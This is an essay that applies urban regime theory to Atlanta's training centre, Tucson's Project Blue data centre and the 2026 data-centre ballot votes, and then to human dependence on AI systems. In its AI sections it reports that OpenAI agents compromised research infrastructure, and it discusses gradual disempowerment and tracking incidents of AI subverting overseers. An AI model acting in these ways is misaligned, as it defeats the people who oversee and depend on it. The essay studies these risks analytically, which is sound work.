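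That month the City of Atlanta (2023) put the budget at roughly $90 million. The foundation was to raise about a third from donors and another third through a private loan and tax credits. Sewell, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Atlanta’s Cop City the answer to public safety?* that the city had also agreed to a 30-year contract worth $36 million. Together with the $31 million, this came to $67 million of public money, about twice what the donors had promised, though the city would pay much of it over decades. The final cost was about $117 million. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta's Public Safety Training Center Finally Opens after Years of Protests* (2025) reports that the city attributes most of the increase to security at the site.

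Supporters said the city was losing officers, its old facilities were unfit, and better training would reduce the improper use of force. The fire chief called some of the old buildings "deplorable" and said his department had been forced to evacuate several, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *From skid pad to train car* (2026). Officials also denied that they were building on a forest. DeKalb County's *Atlanta Mayor Andre Dickens, DeKalb CEO Michael Thurmond Announce Protection and Enhancement* describes the site as land that earlier users had cleared of hardwood trees, with rubble covering much of it, and promises to keep the other 300 acres green.

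Opponents called the project "Cop City". They feared that its mock streets and shooting range would make the police more like an army, and that building there would harm a large urban forest that protects a mostly Black area from flooding. Sewell and colleagues argue that housing and mental health care would do more for public safety. Even if Atlanta needed new classrooms, as it may well have, it did not necessarily need this design on this site. Bottoms said the city had no other site available, but residents could hardly check this because, according to Lewis, most of the planning took place in private.

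In January 2023 a state trooper shot and killed an activist, Manuel Terán, while police were clearing protesters from the site. Gunfire also wounded a trooper. Police say Terán fired first, which opponents dispute. Officials estimated the damage to construction equipment and police vehicles at more than $10 million. The state charged dozens of activists, but its prosecutions have suffered repeated setbacks. A judge dismissed charges against three people accused of trying to set fire to a contractor's office, though two of them still face federal charges (Abusaid 2026, *Georgia AG’s case against training center protesters ‘political,’ judge rules*).

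### A petition that nobody counted

In June 2023 opponents began a petition to repeal the ordinance that authorised the lease. They needed valid signatures from 58,231 registered city voters. In September they delivered 16 boxes, which they said held 116,000 signatures, but the city refused to count them while a lawsuit over who could collect signatures was under way.

Four news organisations counted about 108,500 petition entries and checked a random sample of 1,000 against the voter rolls. FOX 5 Atlanta's *It’s uncertain if push to ‘Stop Cop City’ got enough valid signers* reports that 47.5 percent matched eligible voters and another 5.2 percent might have. Even if every doubtful entry was valid, the best estimate is about 1,000 signatures short of the number required. But the margin of error is about 3,400 signatures either way, so the organisers may have had enough. Disputes over deadlines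 and collectors could have disqualified many more signatures.

Four DeKalb residents brought the lawsuit because they wanted to collect signatures inside the city, which only Atlanta residents could do. In January 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against them, two to one. Branch (2026) wrote the majority opinion in *Baker v. City of Atlanta*, relying on a 1998 Georgia Supreme Court decision that residents can use petitions to change a city's charter but not to repeal an ordinary ordinance. Branch concluded that the plaintiffs could not suffer irreparable harm from being kept out of a process that did not exist. The dissenting judge, Kevin Newsom, replied that the Constitution protects people who campaign for a petition even if the petition is bound to fail.

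Georgia's constitution gives county residents broader referendum rights. In Coweta County, near Atlanta, more than 11,000 signatures forced a referendum on a $17 billion data centre (Hansen, 2026, *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center*).

Atlanta's training centre had been open for months when the appeals court ruled. Dickens cut the ribbon on 29 April 2025 alongside Brian Kemp, the Republican governor, and about 650 recruits trained there in the first year. The court noted that the lease still exists and that voters could in principle repeal it. One of the plaintiffs, the pastor Keyanna Jones, told the Atlanta Community Press Collective that she would keep fighting for a vote (*Federal appeals court rules against 'Cop City' referendum*, 2026).

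### The old coalition, or one project?

Much of this looks like Atlanta's regime before 1988. Black elected officials and large companies worked through a private organisation and settled the main questions before most residents had heard of the plan. Opponents made the project slower and more expensive but could not stop it.

People in Atlanta disagree about whether the old arrangement survives. Axios' *Is it time for a new Atlanta Way?* takes its title from the local name for private bargaining between Black leaders and white business people. Council member Michael Julian Bond complained that the protesters had not attempted real communication, whereas student activists in the 1960s had asked to meet the business owners they planned to protest against. Former mayor Shirley Franklin thought Atlanta had grown too much since the 1996 Olympics for its old structures to keep working.

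The training centre is weak evidence of a surviving regime because it was fairly easy to coordinate. The city already owned the land, and the plan needed a council majority, one non-profit organisation, a lender and some willing donors. The project's survival after the change of mayor in 2022 adds little evidence, since the new mayor, Dickens, had already voted for the lease. It is also hard to find a bargain, because the officials and donors appear to have wanted the same building in 2021. In the 1950s, by contrast, Black leaders accepted the businessmen's plans in return for land where Black families could live.

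One training centre also doesn't meet Lambelet's test, which requires repeated exchanges across several large projects. The evidence so far supports only the conclusion that officials and donors completed a project together. It would support a broader conclusion if the same people were also found to be behind the city's main decisions on housing and transport.

### Race and the people outside the bargain

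Regime theory starts with leaders looking for partners, so the thousands of people who signed the petition hardly appear in it. In *Analyzing Urban Politics*, McGovern describes a growing complaint that theories built on the economy treat race as secondary. Research on policing and prisons strengthened this complaint by showing how punishment affects the politics of Black and Latino neighbourhoods. McGovern accepts much of it but wants to keep regime theory because business still has great influence.

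He adds a *mobilisation* stage before governing begins. In it, groups gather resources, come to see themselves as opposed to the existing order, and learn to cooperate across divisions of race and class. Some then join an electoral coalition, and perhaps a governing one. Governments can also demobilise people, for example through heavy policing.

McGovern's example is Jim Kenney, who won Philadelphia's 2015 mayoral election with support from building unions, immigrants, LGBTQ groups, and Black and Latino residents angry about policing. Kenney courted the chamber of commerce within weeks of taking office, as regime theory predicts. But his main proposal was a tax on sugary drinks to pay for nursery education, parks, libraries and social services in schools. He declined to back a fee on developers for affordable housing, which the unions and business opposed, but the council passed one anyway.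 Kenney then agreed to a large increase in housing money. Organised groups had changed the agenda of a governing coalition they did not lead.

A defender of Stone can reply that race was central to *Regime Politics*. The criticism about grassroots groups is harder to answer, and Stone and Whelan largely accept it. They write that the regime concept mostly left out the grassroots, and they treat race as a cause of inequality in its own right. They recommend the sociologist Mary Pattillo's work on Black middle-class brokers who deal with both the elite and poorer residents in a gentrifying part of Chicago. In Atlanta, many activists no longer accepted such brokers. Kamau Franklin, an opponent of the training centre, told Axios that Black officials were not enough unless they shared the movement's values. Anyone who counts "Black leaders" as a single partner will miss this conflict.

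Kenney's allies won more than Atlanta's protesters, who were also numerous and determined, so mobilisation alone does not explain the difference. Kenney had needed his allies' votes, while the protesters had little that Dickens or the donors needed. Dickens won re-election easily in November 2025. Regime theory explains well why the two groups fared differently, but it needs something like McGovern's first stage to explain how a group becomes worth bargaining with.

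### What would show that a regime had ended

Stone's own writings make it difficult to date the end of Atlanta's regime. He put the change of period at about 1980, but his book treats all the years up to 1988 as one stable regime. These are consistent because he warned that periods rarely divide cleanly and that an arrangement can outlive the conditions that produced it. We therefore cannot date the regime's end from a change in the economy. We cannot date it from a lost dispute either, since the executives lost the transit vote of 1968 and won in 1971. Even several quiet years may only be a gap between projects.

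Atlanta's executives had preemptive power because anyone with a large project had to deal with them. So their regime would have ended once other people regularly completed large projects without them, and a mayor could quarrel with them and lose little by it. A researcher could list the ten largest projects of a decade and record who knew about each one before the public did, who paid, and which of these people had worked together before. If few names recurred, even under a mayor the executives liked, the regime would be over. The researcher would have to decide beforehand how much overlap would mean the regime had survived, because otherwise any result could be made to fit either conclusion. Georgia State's expansion around Five Points belongs on the list, but Stone does not say whether the university needed the downtown executives for it.

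That test could refute the claim that Atlanta still has a regime, but the general theory is harder to refute. A city that carried out a demanding programme for ten years without lasting partners outside government would be strong evidence against the theory. So would a coalition with ample money, land and votes that kept failing at easy tasks, provided someone had measured its resources before the failures.

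Stone's revisions make his account more accurate but also harder to refute. If tightly knit regimes belonged to the redevelopment period, a city without one in 2026 does not count against his account. Every city also has a political order of some kind, so that broader concept rules out as little as the governance theory Pierre prefers.

Rast (2015), in *Urban Regime Theory and the Problem of Change*, suggests that Stone could make the new approach more demanding by treating friction between arrangements as a cause of change and by considering formal institutions as well as informal ones. The petition supports his point about formal institutions. Whatever the executives and officials had agreed among themselves, a city boundary kept many of the training centre's neighbours from signing, and a 1998 state court decision defeated the people who wanted to help collect signatures.

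## Tucson and the data-centre votes of 2025 and 2026

Opponents of Atlanta's training centre never got their referendum, but opponents of a huge data centre in Tucson, Arizona, won a unanimous city council vote in August 2025. The developer went ahead anyway, and by December 2026 it had cleared the site and drilled wells.

A data centre is a building full of computers that store information and, increasingly, run AI systems. It needs land, a great deal of electricity and a way to remove heat. The deciding issue in the Tucson dispute was how many of these the city controlled.

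### A project that seemed to need the city

The developer Beale Infrastructure proposed a data centre, Project Blue, on 290 acres of county-owned desert just outside the city limits. In June 2025 the Pima County supervisors voted 3 to 2 to sell the land (AZPM, *Pima County approves $3.6 billion data center project near fairgrounds*, 2025). Two years earlier, a county memo had named Amazon's computing business as the future occupant.

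The county expected $250 million in taxes and fees for local governments over ten years. In Pima County's *Supervisors approve billion-dollar development deal with data center provider*, the head of the regional chamber of commerce called the project "a win-win for everyone". Murphy, writing for a construction trade publication, reported that the company promised 3,000 construction jobs, 180 long-term positions and $10 million a year for the city from the first phase.

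Beale wanted Tucson to annex the site so that the data centre could use city water for cooling. The Arizona Daily Star describes a plan to use drinking-quality water for two years, then treated wastewater from an 18-mile pipeline that Beale would pay for. Beale also promised to replace more water than it used, by conserving or buying supplies elsewhere. Many residents of this desert city did not trust the promise, and others worried about electricity bills and pollution. Hundreds came to public meetings. On 6 August the council voted to end negotiations and drop the annexation.

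Mayor Regina Romero warned that other governments could still allow the project outside the city. Tucson Spotlight's *Tucson council blocks Amazon data center after public outcry* reports that the No Desert Data Center Coalition, the opponents' main organisation, promised to stay vigilant.

### How Beale built without the council

The contract with the county made the land sale conditional on annexation, so many people assumed that the council had ended the project. Beale replied that the condition protected the buyer and that only the buyer could waive it. Beale then waived it. Opponents argued that the county could still refuse to complete the sale. Matt Heinz, a supervisor who supported the project, answered that only fraud or a crime would justify refusing, and that Beale would almost certainly sue if the county refused. Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from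 Pima County* (2025) quotes one opponent who agreed about the lawsuit but thought it worth fighting.

Beale replaced the water-cooling plan with air cooling, which recirculates a small amount of water in a closed loop. It did not ask for more electricity, so more of the supply would go to cooling and less to computing. It drilled its own wells for kitchens, bathrooms and fire safety. Kunichoff (2026), in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*, reports that the wells' owner has state permits to pump about 31 million gallons a year. That would be about 480 gallons a day for each of the 180 permanent workers, far more than kitchens and bathrooms need. But the permits set a maximum, and construction also uses water.

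The Arizona Corporation Commission, an elected state body that regulates utilities, had to approve the data centre's electricity supply. On 3 December 2025 it voted 4 to 1 for a ten-year contract under which Tucson Electric Power would supply 286 megawatts by 2028. If the data centre drew that much all the time, it would use as much electricity as more than 200,000 average American homes.

Meanwhile the county's board of health had unanimously asked the supervisors to apply a county ordinance on heavy users of water and power before making a final decision. The county's lawyer said too little time remained before the sale had to close, and a majority of the supervisors declined, as AZ Luminaria (2025) reports. Two weeks later the supervisors voted 3 to 2 for an agreement that recorded Beale's promises on air cooling, renewable energy and $15 million in donations. Andrés Cano, who voted against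 it, called it a "press release with an exit door". On renewable energy, for instance, Beale agreed only to make "commercially reasonable efforts". The sale closed on Christmas Eve and brought the county about $20.9 million.

At each stage, officials could say that somebody else had made the main decision. One state commissioner pointed out that the county had approved the zoning. The county considered itself bound by a contract it had signed in June, before the largest protests. The city had refused to supply water but had no authority over the land. Opponents had been able to block one way of cooling the computers, but the people who controlled the other things the project needed were willing to provide them.

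The Arizona Daily Star reported that Amazon withdrew from the project after the change to air cooling, and that Beale was talking to Meta. Beale told the state commission that it would have a customer by the time the centre opened. In December 2025 Beale planned to begin operating in 2027. A year later, it said the first phase could be finished by the end of 2028. After the commission let requests for a rehearing lapse, the state's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced that she would appeal against the electricity contract.

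### A growth machine with distant partners

The growth-machine account focuses on local landowners who profit when a place grows. In Tucson the landowner was the county, which sold the land at its appraised value. The county expected local governments to collect about twelve times the sale price in taxes and fees over ten years, so this revenue was a bigger attraction than the proceeds of the sale.

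The other local supporters were typical of a growth machine. The chamber of commerce wanted investment, and construction workers in high-visibility vests filled seats at the supervisors' December meeting. The electricity company could gain a customer that used as much power as a city, without any growth in population. But a local newspaper, one of the mainstays of Molotch's growth machine, has little to gain from a project that creates 180 jobs.

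The technology company that will use the computers has much weaker ties to Tucson. Amazon could leave, and Beale could look for a replacement without moving the site. Atlanta's old executives, by contrast, expected to deal with their mayor again. Beale's $15 million in donations, partly for scholarships and apprenticeships, resemble the small opportunities that Atlanta's coalition could offer, and equal about 0.4 percent of the project's announced cost. Residents also have less bargaining power when the main customer doesn't need their votes or their business.

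If the figures for cost and jobs cover the same phase, Project Blue would cost about $20 million per permanent job. A data centre with so few workers and local suppliers may not help nearby firms as much as the large factories that Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti studied.

The stronger case for data centres is their tax revenue. A data centre brings very few new residents, whose costs worried Santa Barbara's council, so most of its taxes can pay for services to people already there. Rex Scott, who chaired the Pima County supervisors, made roughly this argument to AZ Luminaria. The county has since divided the money from the land sale among purposes that include neighbourhood investment, environmental health and help with utility bills (Schutte, 2026, *Pima County Directs $20.8 Million in Project Blue Land Sale Proceeds*). The argument is weaker where governments waive the taxes. Ruddock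 (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites research that puts the cost of Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centres at nearly $3.3 billion.

### Who pays for the power

Supporters also say that a data centre can lower other customers' electricity bills. A utility has large fixed costs, such as power lines, and a new customer who pays part of them leaves less for the others to pay. In Tucson, the contract requires the developer to pay minimum monthly bills and the full cost of equipment that serves only its campus. The commissioners who voted for the contract said that if they refused, the developer could still buy power at the standard rate for large customers, without these protections. One of them said that the utility has "an obligation to serve all customers within their territory" (Arizona Corporation Commission, 2025).

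Suppose a utility builds a power station mainly to serve one data centre, and the station takes thirty years to pay off. If the centre closes after ten, households will have to cover the remaining cost unless the closing company pays it or new customers appear. Rachel Walden, the commissioner who voted no, supports the industry but wanted a longer contract and tougher terms for leaving. The utility answered that a growing region would use the capacity anyway, AZ Luminaria reports.

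Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School reviewed nearly fifty regulatory cases about data centres in *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025). They argue that special contracts can shift costs to other customers, and that confidentiality makes this hard for outsiders to detect. Utilities also have a motive to build, because regulators let them earn a return on what they invest. In Arizona, Mayes made the related complaint that the contract let the utility and the developer set their own rate.

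*Tucson Electric Power bills going up* (Cree, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the commission approved an increase of about $13 a month for most of the utility's residential customers. Project Blue was still under construction, so its electricity use did not cause the increase. But residents who had heard that data centres would hold bills down still had no reason to believe it.

### The votes of 3 November 2026

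By then the dispute had spread across the country. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres and sided against the industry in 40. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists what was at stake in those 40.

| What voters did | Number |
|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 |
| Approved partial bans, such as bans on large centres | 12 |
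| Approved six-month pauses | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules | 2 |
| Required a public vote on certain developments | 2 |
| Required financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 |
| Approved advisory statements of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected advisory statements of support | 7 |
| Rejected changes that would have allowed or advanced particular projects | 6 |

Nine of these results were advisory and seven concerned particular sites. The other 24 set general rules, often before any company had applied to build. Voters had also backed limits in all six earlier measures that year.

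Campaigners choose where to collect signatures, so data centres' 40 losses in 41 ballot votes do not measure national opinion. Opposition nonetheless appears to be broad. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Political groups backed by the AI industry spent millions of dollars on the elections but achieved little.

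The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people. The company Applied Digital announced plans for a data centre there in August 2025, and the council approved it the next month. Residents who felt ambushed then proposed requiring an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city could approve large industrial projects. Voters rejected the proposal by 325 to 105.

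The measure would not have affected Applied Digital's project, according to Greenwood (2026) in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, so the result should not be read as a vote for data centres. Mayor Blake Hankey said that the measure also covered other businesses and would cost too much for a small city to administer. The regional chamber of commerce supported him and, with some residents, paid for leaflets. A supporter of the measure told the Minot Daily News (*Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, 2026) that officials had rewritten the ballot summary to make it sound more burdensome. Harwood's coalition persuaded a majority of local voters, which Tucson's could not do. It helped that the data centre was already under construction and nobody was asking to stop it.

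### Higher governments can help either side

A city's ban applies only within the city. Romero's warning came true in Tucson without any new law because the site was under the county's jurisdiction. Federal land offers developers another route, since local zoning has much less force there. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and make federal land available for them. DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say* lists 17 proposed campuses among the 35 developments.

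State politics moved the other way in November 2026, when Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas and Keisha Lance Bottoms won that of Georgia, both after calling for a pause on new data centres. Bottoms had backed the police and fire training centre as mayor of Atlanta. Georgia's Democrats also won control of the state's utility commission, which may matter more than a town's ban, since a similar commission approved Project Blue's power. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity. A company will find it harder to avoid several of the largest states at once than to move from one Ohio town to the next.

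### Stopped, moved or changed

Local opposition can stop projects. Data Center Watch, a research project of an AI security company, estimated that opposition blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. The news site Heatmap counted at least 25 cancellations after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024. These totals do not show how many of the companies built elsewhere, and some cancellations may not last. Project Blue could reasonably have been counted as stopped in the week after Tucson's council vote, but it continued.

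Pressure from opponents in Tucson is the most likely reason that Project Blue will not use city water to cool its computers, which had been one of their main objections. They also led the county to put time limits on new confidentiality agreements with developers, although Ferguson (2026), in *Another secret data center*, found that older agreements still kept a proposal near the town of Sahuarita secret. But by refusing, the city lost the pipeline, the revenue that Beale had promised and the chance to write conditions into a development agreement of its own.

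More proposals have followed in Marana, Sahuarita and neighbouring Cochise County. SpaceX wants to build what would be Arizona's largest data centre in Cochise County, according to *SpaceX proposes massive data center in Southern Arizona* (Migoya, 2026). As in San Francisco's antiregime, residents who can defeat one proposal still have to be ready for the next.

A few of the November measures did more than refuse data centres. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, and sets enforceable standards for their effects on the community. Developers there will have to offer terms that residents might accept. But even Grove City's voters will decide only about a building and its surroundings, and none of the 41 measures gave residents a say in what the computers would do, who could use them or on what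 terms. A town that bans data centres will still use AI systems that run elsewhere, under rules the companies set.

Some organisers in Tucson have begun to look beyond individual sites and want the city to replace Tucson Electric Power with a public utility, which would let residents elect the people who negotiate with large customers. The city would need to finance, acquire and run an electricity network, which is much harder than winning a council vote. Because Project Blue's site is outside the city limits, a utility that served only the city would have no control over its power supply.

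## AI systems as partners that people cannot do without

A town that votes against a data centre will still use AI systems that run elsewhere, and may rely on them more each year. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over economies, cultures and governments through this reliance, even if no AI system tried to seize power. They expect this to happen in small steps, as AI systems become cheaper or better than people at one job after another.

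### Why institutions have served people

Nothing guarantees that large institutions will do what people want, but they do a fair amount of it, and Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why. People steer institutions explicitly by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. People also have implicit influence because institutions depend on human work and thought, and so have to keep enough people healthy, trained and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence may matter more than the explicit kind, and that we overlook it because every society so far has had it.

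Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply a cup of coffee mainly for the pay, and customers can afford it mainly because they are paid for their own work. If AI systems did most of the work, wages would shrink and most people would have less influence as customers. An employer who preferred to keep people in charge would risk losing business to one who did not. Students would have less reason to spend years learning a job that a machine might soon do, so human skills could decline even before machines took over the work.

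Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who obey most laws without force. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this need pushed rulers to become more responsive, for example by providing schools and political rights. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to respond to its citizens. Even a harmful ideology has needed living followers, which limited how much it could harm them. That limit would weaken if AI systems created and spread most ideas. These changes would also reinforce one another, because companies that profited from replacing workers could spend the profits on influencing politics and public opinion.

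In the milder outcome, people might grow richer but have less say in decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. In the worse outcome, AI systems would outcompete people for land and energy until some necessities became unaffordable.

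Regime theory rests on a similar idea, that those who contribute what a governing coalition needs get to shape its agenda. The parallel is an inference, since Stone wrote about banks and voters, and Kulveit and colleagues draw on Tilly for their argument about states. But Atlanta's history supports it. The businessmen stopped needing the votes of the Perry Homes tenants, and the tenants never got their railway line. Kulveit and colleagues in effect fear that nearly everyone could end up in the tenants' position.

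Their claim about taxes is harder to test because no government has yet been able to do without both its citizens' taxes and their work. Norway's government collects a lot of money from oil and gas and has stayed democratic, perhaps because its voters had secured their rights before the country found oil. But it still needs its people to teach, nurse and serve in the army.

### How much research AI systems do

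Companies that build AI systems also use them heavily in their own research, so they are a good place to look for early signs of dependence. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so its accuracy depends on how well Claude judges such work.

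OpenAI studied the tasks its researchers gave to AI agents, which are systems that can carry out a series of steps without further instructions. It estimated that agents finished 23 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention in March, and 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

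These figures do not show which company has automated more of its research. Anthropic's is a share of all its research work, while OpenAI's is a success rate on delegated tasks, which could be high even if researchers delegated very little. The success rate also varies widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of training-run checks but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

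METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the conclusion is hard for others to check.

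### Which decisions people still make

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) stated that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up very little of what the company's agents wrote. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

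People may not keep their lead in choosing what research to do next. OpenAI's staff said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. Anthropic tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions, where someone had to choose the next step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Much of daily research consists of such choices, though matching a researcher's judgment is not the same as improving on it.

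Anthropic has also described a case in which Claude diagnosed a fault in a data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer could refuse, but she needed time to understand the repair to have good reasons for refusing. Checking work can take longer than producing it. On 6 October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

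The clearest recent decision by people came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed *pretraining* its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well it does what people want. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that he had called in September for slower AI development.

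Anthropic's executives can evidently stop a major project even though Claude leads a quarter of the research. But Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this kind of pressure may lead a company to keep the right to pause but use it less often as it stands to lose more by pausing. The delay also does not show how well Anthropic's staff could work without Claude, since they may well have used Claude to improve the security and alignment that the delay was for.

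### A worked example

Suppose people and AI systems at a laboratory together produce 100 units of useful research. AI systems alone would produce 0, because no result counts until people approve it. People alone could produce 90.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a joint product in 1953. Imagine that the two parties join the project one after the other, with either order equally likely, and credit each with whatever its arrival adds. If people arrive first they add 90, and if they arrive second they add 100, so on average they add 95. For two parties the formula is:

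people's share = ½ × (people alone) + ½ × (both together − AI alone)

If people then lose practice and can produce only 10 alone, their veto stays just as strong, but their share falls to 55.

| Situation | People alone | AI alone | Together | People's share | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are skilled and hold a veto | 90 | 0 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| People lose skills but keep the veto | 10 | 0 | 100 | 55 | 45 |
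| The joint product also triples | 10 | 0 | 300 | 155 | 145 |
| People lose both skills and the veto | 10 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 95 |

The first two rows differ because of what people lose by using the veto. Skilled people who refuse to work with AI systems give up 10 units, while people who have lost their skills give up 90. The second group can still refuse, much as San Francisco's residents could stop office towers without being able to house newcomers. In the third row, people receive more than they ever did, though their share of the total has fallen to about half. This resembles the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and people could easily mistake it for progress on every count.

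The formula is a rule for crediting contributions and does not predict how people will bargain with AI systems or their owners. It credits people with at least half the product as long as AI alone produces nothing, but this is reassuring only if people can use their veto whenever they want. The example also treats "people" as a single party, although the engineer who approves a repair and the executive who delays a model have very different powers.

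METR's estimates allow a rough guess at where Anthropic stands between 90 and 10. If its models improve at 1.9 times the old rate, and AI assistance explains 80 percent of the extra 0.9, people without AI would manage about 1.2 times the old rate, or a little over 60 percent of the present pace. This guess is subject to the uncertainty in METR's figures, and it assumes that staff could return to their old working methods without losing time.

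People who rely on AI systems might not find it easy to do without them. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance declined as researchers took these problems to AI agents, and one team stopped holding sessions to work on other improvements. That decision was sensible, but a company that makes many like it will have fewer people who are practiced at helping one another if the agents become unavailable.

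### Who the partner is

Atlanta's bankers wanted particular things from the city and could refuse a loan until they got them. An AI agent working through a list of software faults may have no agenda that would lead it to withhold its work. It can still break rules and do things nobody wanted, but that is different from bargaining over what the company should do next. OpenAI, for example, temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

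If AI systems have no agenda, the real partners are the companies that own them, because these companies set the price, decide what the systems will refuse to do and can cut off a customer. This problem is more familiar in regime theory. A hospital that cannot run without a company's model will consider that company's wishes without being threatened, as a finance director considers a bank's. It also means that Amodei's veto belongs to Anthropic and not to people in general, since the hospital had no say in the delay.

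Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could concentrate power among a few people, but they think much of that power might pass to AI systems, which could work too fast and at too large a scale for anyone to oversee closely. OpenAI's experience in July gives this some support, since the company has more access to its agents than any customer would. However, the company did discover the problem and stop the training. For now the evidence favours treating owners as the partners, while watching whether their control over their systems weakens.

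Depending on a tool also differs from depending on an ally. A city cannot do without electricity, but only the company that supplies it may get a seat on a committee. Dependence gives somebody power if they control the supply, want something in return and would be hard to replace. In August, OpenAI saw how replaceable one kind of model was when it restricted work on its Astra models because they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing devoted to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the difference, apparently because researchers had found other uses for the machines.

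These figures measure computing time, not results, so the work may have suffered. They suggest that an organisation with several models to choose from is in a stronger position than one that relies on a single supplier. They also suggest that halting one project, as Anthropic did in November, may do more to move research elsewhere than to slow it. Even an organisation that can easily change suppliers may have forgotten how to work without AI.

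### More capable citizens

AI could also strengthen people who now have little to offer a governing coalition. Neighbourhood groups often lack the money for lawyers, planners and economists. San Francisco's opponents of office towers were lucky to have a campaigner who could pick apart the Chamber of Commerce's figures. An AI system could give many more groups that kind of help.

Anthropic has studied whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. It analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The estimated value of the typical task, based on comparison with freelance job postings, rose by about 25 percent over that period. However, these people had already chosen to use a coding tool, and the study does not concern groups trying to govern a city.

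Software could write a group's minutes and its economic plan, but it would not by itself supply the volunteers that Atlanta's neighbourhood movement lost or the large employers that Harold Washington lacked. Developers and city officials can use the same software, so even if a group becomes much better at objecting, its opponents may improve just as much at answering. The evidence for a benefit would be stronger if groups with access to AI began to complete projects that similar groups could not complete before.

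In the terms of the worked example, such help increases what people and AI can produce together, but people can do more on their own only if they learn from it.

### A published reply

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had proposed a related account of gradual risk. It objects that such scenarios all assume, explicitly or not, that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people slowly lose power. The paper describes its critique as mechanism-based. That standard is reasonable because anyone proposing a scenario made of many small steps needs to explain how each one leads to the next.

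Kulveit and colleagues explain how competition would lead companies to hand work to AI systems and how falling wages would reduce customers' influence. Their claim that nothing would interrupt this process is weaker. Voters may demand limits, as they did for data centres, and companies may delay their models. Kulveit and colleagues answer that rivals will displace whoever resists. This prediction can now be tested, because Anthropic has delayed a model and its rivals may not have. If Anthropic keeps its position, competition leaves more room for such choices than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. However, Anthropic's six-week delay is a mild test, and a longer one would tell us more.

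OpenAI's figures somewhat support the argument that people lose influence as AI progresses, since agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months. But the figures only measure completed tasks, and the argument also requires evidence that this progress causes people to lose influence.

### What researchers could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies and outside organisations track capital's share of research spending, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the people overseeing them. These measures would record what people and AI systems each contribute. Regime theory suggests additional measures.

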